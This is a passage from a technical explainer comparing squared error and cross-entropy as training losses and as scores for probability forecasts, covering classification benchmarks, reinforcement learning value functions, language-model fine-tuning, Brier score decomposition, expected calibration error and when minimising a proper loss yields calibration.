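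| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 1,000 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| *Word error rate (lower is better)* | | | | |
| Librispeech, recurrent network | 1,000 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Librispeech, Transformer | 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.2% |

Hui and Belkin report that squared error did at least as well as cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks. Their tables list 27 tasks, not counting a second accuracy measure for ImageNet. Squared error was better in 17, equal in 5 and worse in 5. When models were trained for the same number of epochs with both losses, squared error did at least as well in 20 of the 27.

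The two losses gave results within half a percentage point of each other in 19 of the 27 tasks. Squared error did better in six of the other eight, but those six results come from only three datasets. Three are from different networks trained on MRPC, and two are the word and character error rates of a single Librispeech network.

Of the ten tasks with two classes, squared error did better than cross-entropy on six, equally well on three and worse on one. It gained 0.8, 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points on the three MRPC tasks, but the differences on the other seven ranged from −0.1 to 0.3. MRPC is also the smallest of the two-class datasets, with about 3,700 training examples. For yes/no outcomes, the study gives good evidence that squared error can match cross-entropy, but much weaker evidence that it generally does better.

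### What squared error needed

Besides replacing the softmax with linear outputs, Hui and Belkin changed the step size in some tasks. For most datasets with 42 or more classes, they replaced ordinary squared error with a rescaled version. If c is the correct class, K is the number of classes and fᵢ is the output for class i, the rescaled squared error is

(1/K) [k(f_c − M)² + Σ fᵢ²], with the sum over the incorrect classes.

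The number k gives the correct class more weight, and M replaces its usual target of 1. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary squared error, averaged over the classes. Hui and Belkin used k = 1 and M = 15 for the speech tasks with 42 and 52 classes, and k = 15 and M = 30 for ImageNet and the speech tasks with 1,000 classes. They did not rescale the loss for Enwik8, even though it has 204 classes, and it was one of the five tasks on which squared error did worse.

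Rescaling speeds up training by making the starting slope steeper. When all the outputs are near zero, the slope for the correct class has a size of 2kM/K. With 1,000 classes, this is 0.002 for ordinary squared error and 0.9 for the rescaled version, close to the starting slope of 0.999 for cross-entropy.

Rescaling also means that the outputs are no longer probabilities. If class i has probability pᵢ, its expected loss is proportional to kpᵢ(fᵢ − M)² + (1 − pᵢ)fᵢ². Setting the slope to zero gives the best output:

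fᵢ / M = kpᵢ / (1 + (k − 1)pᵢ).

Dividing the output by M therefore gives a number whose odds are k times the true odds. With k = 15 and M = 30, a class with a probability of 0.1 gets an output of 18.75. Dividing by 30 gives 0.625, or odds of 5 to 3, and dividing those odds by 15 gives 1 to 9, which is a probability of 0.1. The most likely class still has the highest output, so the rescaling has to be undone only when probabilities are needed. *Cut your losses with squentropy* modifies this loss further by including cross-entropy.

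Even with rescaling, squared error needed more training when there were 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 took 50% more training steps than with cross-entropy, and the recurrent Librispeech network took 30 epochs instead of 20.

### Was the loss responsible for the differences?

The comparison favored cross-entropy in one respect, because earlier researchers had chosen the networks and most of the settings to work well with that loss. Hui and Belkin expect squared error to improve further with networks designed for it.

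The step sizes may have favoured squared error, though. Hui and Belkin used a step size 2 to 2.5 times as large for squared error as for cross-entropy on all three MRPC tasks, where squared error gained the most. The step sizes were equal in six of the other seven two-class tasks. The LSTM+CNN network reached 98.3% accuracy on its MRPC training data with squared error but only 92.5% with cross-entropy, so larger steps might also have helped cross-entropy. But a poorer fit can't explain the gain with BERT, which reached more than 99% accuracy on the training data with both losses.

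Training accuracy also helps to explain the result for EfficientNet. The network fit its training data less well with squared error, classifying 75.1% of the images correctly, against 81.4% with cross-entropy. A different step size or more training might have narrowed the gap. Hui and Belkin caution against concluding from this one network that cross-entropy is better for images in general.

The speech results don't isolate the effect of squared error either. Some of the speech models originally combined cross-entropy with CTC, a loss equal to the negative log-probability of the whole transcript. Hui and Belkin replaced only the cross-entropy, so the "squared error" networks still learned partly from a logarithmic loss. Similarly, BERT had already learned from text with cross-entropy before Hui and Belkin trained it further with each loss. Golik and colleagues had previously found that squared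 error works well after cross-entropy training.

Hui and Belkin also conclude that squared error is less sensitive to the random start. They report a smaller spread in 21 of 28 tasks, while their table shows a smaller standard deviation in 19 of the 27 tasks. Either count is suggestive, but five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If two methods were equally variable and their results were normally distributed, five runs of each would give one standard deviation more than twice the other about a fifth of the time.

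The study did not assess the quality of the probabilities. Hui and Belkin argue that accuracy matters more in many applications, and that networks trained with cross-entropy often give unreliable probabilities. They cite a comparison by Kline and Berardi (2005) that examined probability estimates and favoured cross-entropy, but only in networks with at most five units per layer.

*Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites Hui and Belkin's results as one reason for studying squared error. It proves how quickly the error rate of classifiers trained with squared error falls under a "hard margin" condition, which keeps the true probability at least a fixed distance from 0.5. If that distance is 0.2, an output that is off by 0.1 still falls on the correct side of 0.5, so the decisions can become accurate well before the probabilities do. The result supports using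 squared error for classification but doesn't show that cross-entropy is worse.

### Why many classes are hard for squared error

Rescaled squared error builds on *Exploring the role of loss functions in multiclass classification* (Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak, 2020), which points out that squared error constrains a network's outputs more than cross-entropy does. With linear outputs, squared error requires an output of exactly 1 for the correct class and exactly 0 for every other class, while cross-entropy only requires the correct class's logit to be well above the others.

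They show that this difference can be extreme for a linear classifier. Suppose there are 100 classes, each a single point, evenly spaced around a circle. The classifier takes a point's two coordinates as inputs and has 100 outputs, one per class. If the weights for each class point towards that class's position on the circle, the correct class always has the highest logit. Scaling up all the weights then brings cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. Squared error can't get close to zero, because the classifier can't set 100 outputs independently using only two inputs. Its lowest value is 1 − 2/100, or 98%, of the loss from outputting zero for every class.

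However, a high loss does not necessarily mean low accuracy. In this example, the weights that minimise squared error also point towards the classes' positions but are shorter. The correct class gets an output of 0.02 and its nearest neighbours get 0.01996, so the classifier still picks the right class every time. To explain a difference in accuracy, we also have to look at what happens during training.

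Demirkaya and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a network with 36.5 million weights. With 25 randomly chosen classes, both losses reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but cross-entropy did better on test images. With all 100 classes, cross-entropy still fitted the training data perfectly, but squared error stalled below 20% accuracy on test images, even after an extensive search for a better step size. The network had about seven weights for every output it had to fit, so a shortage of weights probably doesn't explain the low accuracy.

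They then multiplied the weight on the correct class by √(K − 1), which is about 10 for 100 classes (k = 10 and M = 1 in the rescaled formula). Accuracy rose to above 90% on the training images and about 65% on test images. This makes sense because each output has a target of 1 for only one image in 100, so a network that always outputs nearly 0 already has a small loss. The extra weight raises the correct class's share of the total weight from 1% to about 9%. Too much weight is harmful, because a network can then get a low loss by outputting 1 for every class. When Demirkaya and colleagues made the weight very large, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing.

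Squared error also trained more slowly and was less accurate on 25 kinds of mammal than on 25 random classes, which suggests that similar classes make the problem worse. But the earlier experiment with a softmax on the same photographs showed that squared error can work with 100 classes even without extra weight on the correct class.

### Predicting future rewards

Cross-entropy's advantage is clearer in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Many such programs train a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given situation. The target is a single number, such as 2.3, so developers normally use squared error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced this number with a probability distribution so that they could use cross-entropy.

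They divided the range of values into bins and had the network give each bin a probability through a softmax. The network's prediction is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities. The simplest way to turn a target of 2.3 into a distribution is to put a probability of 0.7 on the bin at 2 and 0.3 on the bin at 3, so that the average is still 2.3. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on 2.3 and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls within it. With their usual settings, this spreads the target over about six bins.

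Cross-entropy with HL-Gauss targets outperformed squared error by about 30% on single Atari games, 40% on the word game Wordle and 67% on a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects. When one network learned many Atari games or variants of a game, scores were 1.8 to 2.1 times as high with cross-entropy as with squared error. On variants of the game Asteroids, increasing the network's size made performance much worse with squared error and slightly better with cross-entropy.

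Farebrother and colleagues ran further tests to find out where the gain came from. Keeping the bins and the softmax but training with squared error brought no improvement, so the new form of output was not enough on its own. Cross-entropy with the simpler two-bin targets did worse than squared error on Atari, so much of the benefit depends on spreading the target over neighbouring bins.

Cross-entropy's advantage also depended on noise. A quarter of the time, the standard Atari test repeats the program's previous action instead of the one it chose. Without this randomness, the two losses performed about equally. Adding random noise to the rewards also hurt cross-entropy less than it hurt mean squared error.

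These results don't carry over directly to yes/no outcomes. If the only possible values are 0 and 1, there are no bins in between to spread the target over, and the method reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. Value functions are also trained on targets that depend partly on the network's own predictions and so shift during training, whereas the labels in most classification datasets stay fixed.

### Language models

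Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Tsiolis and colleagues note that developers typically use cross-entropy for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Their formulas suggest that squared error is unattractive at this stage because it learns slowly. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, squared error through a softmax would take about 2,000 times as long as cross-entropy to learn a class in their idealised model. The gap should be much smaller in practice, because optimisers for language models usually adjust the step size for each weight.

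Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, tested squared error on networks that translate or summarise text. They kept the softmax and measured the squared error between its probabilities for all possible next tokens and the one-hot label. When they trained from scratch, squared error was slower and gave worse results than cross-entropy on all three datasets. Their settings came from work with cross-entropy, which may explain part of the difference.

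Squared error did better when used to fine-tune models already trained with cross-entropy. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B are language models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

| Model and test | Cross-entropy throughout | Squared error for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 |
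| Larger model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation tasks | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| LLaMA-13B, average of four translation tasks | 20.7 | 22.4 |

Squared error did not improve every result. Some of the translation models had been trained on softened labels, which give a little probability to every token to discourage overconfidence. Fine-tuning these models with ordinary squared error lowered their average BLEU score from 33.9 to 33.6. Softening the labels for squared error too, and adding a logarithmic penalty for very low probabilities, raised it to 34.5. On open-ended questions, the LLaMA models fine-tuned with squared error did better overall, but those fine-tuned with cross-entropy did better on writing, role play and science.

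Fine-tuning with squared error also made the log score on test data considerably worse, even though the translations improved. This is a drawback for anyone who needs the probabilities of rare words, because squared error penalizes errors in those probabilities much less than the log score does.

Newer experiments have not settled the matter. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that small models learned the most prominent patterns in the text first with either loss. Under squared error the logits then converged to fixed values, while under cross-entropy they kept growing. The two losses can therefore lead to similar learning at first, but the result does not show which model predicts better.

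*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) compared the losses in a different kind of language model, which generates a whole passage at once by gradually turning random numbers into vectors that represent tokens. The models had 140 to 171 million weights and had already been trained with cross-entropy. Jiang and colleagues trained them on about 614 million more tokens with each loss, repeating each run three times.

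They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, for which lower is better. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of generated text. For real text that the models had not seen, they calculated an upper bound on each model's own perplexity and a simplified estimate that is not a bound. The table compares versions with fixed token vectors.

| Measure | Web text: cross-entropy | Web text: squared error | News text: cross-entropy | News text: squared error |
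|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 53.6 | 34.9 | 89.9 | 80.1 |
| Unseen text, upper bound | 38.4 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 55.5 |
| Unseen text, simplified estimate | 28.3 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 35.4 |

Models trained with squared error generated more predictable text on both datasets, but cross-entropy did better on three of the four measures for unseen text. Repetitive text can also be predictable, so low perplexity alone does not mean the writing is good. As in the translation experiments, squared error improved the model's output but usually worsened its log score on real text. In both sets of experiments, training with squared error started from a model already trained with cross-entropy.

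## How should the trained network's probabilities be scored?

A network's probabilities are usually scored with the two training losses, computed on held-out data (cases the network did not see in training). Mean squared error is then called the Brier score, and cross-entropy is called the log score. Both are strictly proper, but a single average doesn't show why a network did well or badly.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

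In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts with separate meanings. Suppose a network uses only a few distinct outputs. Group k contains the nₖ cases, out of n, that received the output qₖ, and the event happened in a share ȳₖ of them. The overall share of events, or base rate, is ȳ. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(qₖ − ȳₖ)²

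resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the outputs separate likely events from unlikely ones, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split. By the same algebra as for a single input, the average squared error within group k is (qₖ − ȳₖ)² + ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ). Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability. Averaging the second gives the variance of the outcomes within groups. This equals the total variance, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the variance between groups, which is resolution.

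The table shows an example with 100 cases and a base rate of 0.45.

| Output | Cases | Events | Frequency | Share of reliability | Share of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.03125 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.03125 |

Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. A direct calculation gives the same score. The output was 0.2 away from the outcome in 75 cases and 0.8 away in 25, so the average squared error is (75 × 0.04 + 25 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.19.

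In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert obtains the same parts by comparing three Brier scores. The actual outputs score 0.19. Replacing each output with the observed frequency in its group (0.7 or 0.2) scores 0.185, and forecasting the base rate every time scores 0.2475. Reliability, the part of the score due to miscalibration, is 0.19 − 0.185 = 0.005, and resolution is 0.2475 − 0.185 = 0.0625. This method works for other scores too, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score can be split this way. In the example, the log score is 0.0141 − 0.1325 + 0.6881 = 0.5697.

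The split is useful because the two faults need different fixes. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle fix poor reliability but can't improve resolution. Here, changing every 0.8 to 0.7 would fix the calibration, but separating the cases better would require a better network or more informative inputs. According to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), weather forecasters have used the split for decades, while machine learning researchers routinely report only the total score.

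A network usually gives every case a different output, so each group contains a single case, with a frequency of 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that reliability then equals the whole Brier score, while resolution and uncertainty cancel out. Evaluators therefore put similar outputs into bins, but Siegert explains that the parts may then fail to add up to the Brier score, because the formula replaces each output with its bin's average. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a non-decreasing curve to the outcomes, and warns that such a fit can be too optimistic in small samples.

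### Common misreadings

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. In the example, a network that always output 0.45 would be perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.2475 would be worse than 0.19.

Hoessly lists this among five common misreadings and illustrates them with simulations in which the true risks are known. In one, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that added 0.1 to every true risk had a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did forecasts that added or subtracted 0.1 at random. The first set was miscalibrated because every forecast was too high. The second was almost calibrated, because its errors nearly balanced among cases with the same forecast, but it had lower resolution.

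Even a model that forecasts every risk exactly can score above 0. With the same spread of risks, such a model had a median score of 0.167. A model scores 0 only if every output is 0 or 1 and correct, which Hoessly considers more likely to indicate overfitting or an error than a perfect model.

A useful model can still score close to ȳ(1 − ȳ), the score for forecasting the base rate for everyone. In Hoessly's simulation of osteoporosis, based on survey data in which 7% of people had the disease, forecasting each person's true risk scored only about 0.011 better than forecasting the base rate. In small samples, the true risks can even score worse than the base rate, as they did in 6% of samples of 300 patients when those risks were between 0 and 20%.

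### Base rates and skill scores

*PredictaBoard* (2025) warns that the scale of the Brier score depends on the share of positive cases. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time, but 0.0099 when it happens 1% of the time. In Hoessly's simulations, osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.064, better than the 0.168 scored by forecasts that gave each person's true probability of smoking.

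The Brier skill score tries to correct for this by dividing by the score of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (Brier score of the reference).

Skill is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a score equal to the reference's. If the reference is the base rate, skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, which is 0.0575 / 0.2475 = 0.23 in the worked example.

This removes only part of the problem, because datasets with the same base rate can differ in how predictable their cases are. Two of Hoessly's simulations had a base rate of 50%. In one, the true risks were spread evenly, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179. In the other, the risks clustered nearer to 50%, and perfect forecasts scored 0.200. The flawed forecasts also had the better skill score, 0.28 compared with 0.20 for the perfect ones.

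Pooling groups with different base rates can also give a positive skill score to forecasts that have no skill within any group. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands with different climates, where the best possible forecast is the local average. In a simple version, an event happens on 10% of days on one island and 90% on the other. Forecasting each island's own rate scores 0.09, and forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the skill score is 0.64. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each island separately, which gives a skill of zero. But if a network had to identify the island from a photograph, some of that 0.64 would be real skill. The reference should therefore be whatever forecast people would use without the network.

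Skill scores have statistical faults too. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that when the reference is the sample's own base rate, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, shows that skill scores can also be biased. In his example, two equally good forecasters predict a continuous quantity with normally distributed errors. The expected skill of one relative to the other is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts rather than zero. He prefers the difference between the two scores, which is unbiased. When two networks are scored on the same cases, the uncertainty terms cancel in this difference, so no correction for the base rate is needed.

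### Expected calibration error

Many papers on neural networks report expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration alone. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compares the average output q̄ₘ in each bin with the observed frequency ȳₘ:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |ȳₘ − q̄ₘ|.

With many classes, ECE usually compares the probability of the predicted class with the share of predictions that are correct. In the worked example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

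ECE is not a proper score. A classifier that ignores its inputs and always outputs the base rate can have an ECE of zero (*JUCAL*, 2026). When a model is nearly always right, uniformly high confidence also produces a deceptively low ECE (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026).

In a small sample, ECE can score a forecaster who reports the true probabilities worse than one who always reports 0.5. Suppose 100 cases form ten equal groups with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With ten bins, reporting these probabilities gives an expected ECE of about 0.10, because frequencies based on ten cases vary a lot by chance. Reporting 0.5 every time gives about 0.03. The expected Brier score is better for the true probabilities, at 0.17 compared with 0.25 for always reporting 0.5.

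The result also depends on the bins. Suppose events forecast at 0.62 happen 68% of the time, and equally many events forecast at 0.68 happen 62% of the time. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.65, so the gap is zero even though every forecast is off by 0.06. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this cancellation as a source of error separate from chance variation. Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but contain fewer cases, which increases chance variation.

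*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how the choice of bins changes ECE for one model's published confidences. ECE was 0.133 with five bins of equal width and 0.156 with twenty, but the published confidences did worse than two corrected versions under all five binning rules tested. More sophisticated estimates don't entirely solve the problem, because no method can consistently estimate a squared version of ECE without further assumptions, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

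ECE can still help to diagnose a network whose Brier score is poor, but it shouldn't decide which of two networks is better.

### Comparing networks trained with different losses

If a network can't match the true probabilities, each loss tends to have an advantage on its own score.

This can reverse a ranking, as in the example of the hospital with an inaccurate imported risk model. The cross-entropy model was closer to the true risk for low-risk patients, while the squared-error model was closer for high-risk patients. The cross-entropy model's excess loss is more than four times the squared-error model's under the Brier score, but about half of it under the log score. Reporting only one score could therefore make either loss look better, depending on which score was chosen.

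A fair comparison reports both scores on the same held-out cases. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) did this for forecasts of which brands a language model would mention. Before the results came in, it set the requirement that the main predictor beat three simple baselines on both scores. If the two scores rank the networks differently, the choice depends on the decisions the probabilities will inform, since the log score gives much more weight to decision thresholds near 0 and 1.

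Scoring also requires probabilities, so the outputs of a network trained on labels of −1 and 1, or with rescaled squared error, must be converted first. If the evaluator then recalibrates one network, they should recalibrate the other in the same way, using data outside the final test set for both.

A single wrong output of exactly 0 or 1 makes the average log score infinite. Such outputs often arise when a developer clips linear outputs at 0 and 1. Clipping there can only improve the Brier score, but the log score needs limits strictly between 0 and 1, and the result can depend heavily on where they are. For example, if one of 1,000 forecasts is 0 and the event happens, raising that forecast to 0.001 adds 0.007 to the average log score, while raising it to 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.035. The evaluator should therefore choose the limits before seeing the test results, and report them along with the number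 of outputs they changed.

A sigmoid can also produce exactly 1 through rounding, but no limit is needed if the evaluator calculates the log score from the logit z, using log(1 + exp(−z)) when the event happens and log(1 + exp(z)) when it does not. A logit of 20 for an event that doesn't happen then scores about 20 rather than infinity.

### Scoring a language model's stated confidence

The Brier score can also evaluate probabilities that a model states in words. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The model had to choose one of four answers and state the probability, from 0 to 100%, that its choice was correct. The outcome y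 was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A refusal counted as a random guess with 25% confidence, so models could not improve their scores by declining hard questions.

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the score for always stating one's overall accuracy and the skill relative to that score.

| Respondent | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Always stating own accuracy | Skill |
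|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Murphy's split shows that the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, although the paper interprets a lower score as better calibration. The base rate here is each respondent's share of correct answers, so it varies even though the questions are the same. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer had the lowest ECE and the highest skill but answered fewer questions correctly than either model. One volunteer is weak evidence about people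 in general.

The paper's baseline of 0.1875 is the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse. The baseline is lenient for an accurate model, since one that is right 82.7% of the time could score 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer.

### Scoring a model from samples alone

Some language models can generate text but can't calculate its probability. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built such models, which generate a vector that a second network turns into several tokens at once. The researchers used the Brier score because it can be calculated from samples alone.

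Let P(x) be the model's probability for each possible next token x, and let y be the token that actually follows. Expanding the many-class squared error gives 1 − 2P(y) + Σ P(x)². Subtracting this from 1 gives a version in which higher is better:

score = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)².

Two independent samples from the model, x₁ and x₂, each match y with probability P(y), so the expected number of matches is 2P(y). They match each other with probability Σ P(x)², because both are token x with probability P(x)². Adding 1 for each match with y and subtracting 1 if the samples match each other therefore gives the right score on average, 2P(y) − Σ P(x)².

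Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The estimate from two samples is 1 if at least one is correct, −1 if both are the same wrong token, and 0 otherwise. The first two outcomes have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.13, so the estimate's expected value is 0.75 − 0.13 = 0.62, which equals the score. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over a large test set is precise.

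The full measure, BrierLM, applies the same method to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four scores and multiplies it by 100. Shao and colleagues checked it on ordinary language models, for which they could also calculate cross-entropy. Across models and stages of training, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.991, which is negative because better models have higher BrierLM scores but lower cross-entropy. All these models were trained with cross-entropy, so the agreement may be weaker for other kinds of models.

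The log score has no equally simple estimate. With a fixed number of samples, the expected value of any finite estimate is a polynomial in P(y), and −log P(y) is not a polynomial, so every such estimate is biased. The obvious method, taking the negative logarithm of the share of samples that match y, gives infinity whenever none match.

An unbiased estimate does exist if the number of samples can vary. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, draw samples until one matches y. If the first match comes on draw K, the estimate of the log score is

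1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or 0 if K is 1. This works because −log p equals the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that the first k draws all miss. The term 1/k therefore enters the estimate with exactly the right probability.

The drawback is the number of draws, which averages 1/p. A token with a probability of one in a million takes a million draws on average. Such tokens are rare, but they take so many draws that they keep the overall average high. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the average number of draws per token would equal the number of tokens that could come next. This could be the whole vocabulary, which is typically between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. The Brier score needs only two draws.

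## Does minimising either loss guarantee calibrated probabilities?

Minimising either loss does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. Both expected losses are lowest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but a model that is too inflexible or trained on too little data may not learn them. It may then be miscalibrated, even if training finds the lowest loss available.

### A counterexample with one input

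*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising cross-entropy does not always make logistic regression well calibrated. The user guide for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it directly minimises cross-entropy. In the paper's counterexample, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Every case is therefore negative when x is below −1 and positive when x is above 1, and half the cases in between are positive.

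Logistic regression can't represent the two jumps because its logit is linear in x. Its expected cross-entropy is lowest when the logit is about 1.45x. With a linear output, expected squared error is lowest for the line 0.5 + 0.214x, whose slope is the covariance of x and y (0.5) divided by the variance of x (7/3).

| Range of x | Share of cases | Event happens | Logistic regression | Least-squares line |
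|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | never | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.29 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | half the time | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | always | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.14 |

Both models are miscalibrated. When either outputs 0.7, the event happens half the time, and when either outputs 0.9, it always happens. More data would not help, because each model already minimises its expected loss.

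Both families also contain a perfectly calibrated model, which outputs 0.5 for every case. Its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.143 for the line and 0.125 for the true probabilities. Minimising the loss therefore selects a more useful but miscalibrated model over a calibrated one that does not distinguish between cases.

### Calibration means that relabelling can't help

We can correct the line's faults by replacing its outputs below 0.286 with 0, those above 0.714 with 1 and the rest with 0.5, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.143 to 0.125. This is a relabelling, a rule that replaces each output v with a number that depends only on v. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

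For the proof, group the cases by their output v, and let c(v) be the frequency of the event in each group. If the predictor is calibrated, c(v) equals v, so v is the best label for the group. If it is not, c(v) differs from v in some groups, and changing v to c(v) lowers the loss there. Under squared error, the average reduction in loss is the average of (v − c(v))², which is Murphy's reliability term. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that for every proper loss and any number of classes, the reduction from the best relabelling equals the calibration error.

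Decision trees pass this test. A tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf one probability. Relabelling these probabilities produces another tree of the same shape, so a tree whose leaf values minimise the expected loss is calibrated. Relabelling the outputs of a logistic regression usually produces a model that isn't a logistic regression.

### From perfect to approximate calibration

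Neural networks can't easily reproduce relabellings with sudden jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gentle ones, which change v to v + η(v) and keep the result between 0 and 1. The adjustment η can't change faster than v does, so two outputs that are 0.05 apart receive adjustments that differ by at most 0.05. The post-processing gap is the most that a gentle adjustment can save:

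gap = E[(f(X) − Y)²] − min E[(f(X) + η(f(X)) − Y)²].

The smooth calibration error, or smCE, measures how far the errors follow a pattern that the outputs reveal:

smCE = max E[(Y − f(X)) η(f(X))],

where η can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that obeys the same limit on its rate of change. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. The main theorem states that

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 smCE.

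A predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected squared error by much. For example, if the best such adjustment lowers that error by 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Expanding the square shows that adding η to the outputs reduces the expected squared error by 2E[(Y − f)η] − E[η²]. Since E[η²] is never negative, the reduction is at most 2 smCE. For the lower bound, let β = E[(Y − f)η] for some η, and add βη to the outputs instead. Since η² is at most 1, this reduces the error by at least 2β² − β² = β². Choosing the η with the largest β gives a reduction of at least smCE².

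| Forecasts | Outcomes | smCE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | The event happens half the time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 for half the cases, 0.6 for the rest | Never happens at 0.4, always happens at 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In the first example, the gap equals its lower limit, smCE². In the second, it is close to its upper limit of 0.08.

The second example also shows a problem with ECE that smCE avoids. Without bins, these forecasts have an ECE of 0.4. Moving both towards 0.5 raises ECE towards 0.5, but ECE drops to zero once both reach 0.5, because the event then happens in half of the cases with that forecast. smCE instead falls gradually to zero.

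Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy if the adjustment applies to the logit, but not if it applies to the probability. Suppose two equally common kinds of case have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the forecasts are very close to 0 and 1 respectively. The smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but the reduction in cross-entropy from adjusting the probabilities grows without limit as the forecasts approach 0 and 1.

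### Why a deep network might meet the condition

A deep network can gently adjust its output with a few extra layers. If a network were badly calibrated, a slightly deeper one would therefore have a noticeably lower expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of the best networks would already have found such an easy improvement, which may explain why some large networks are well calibrated without any correction.

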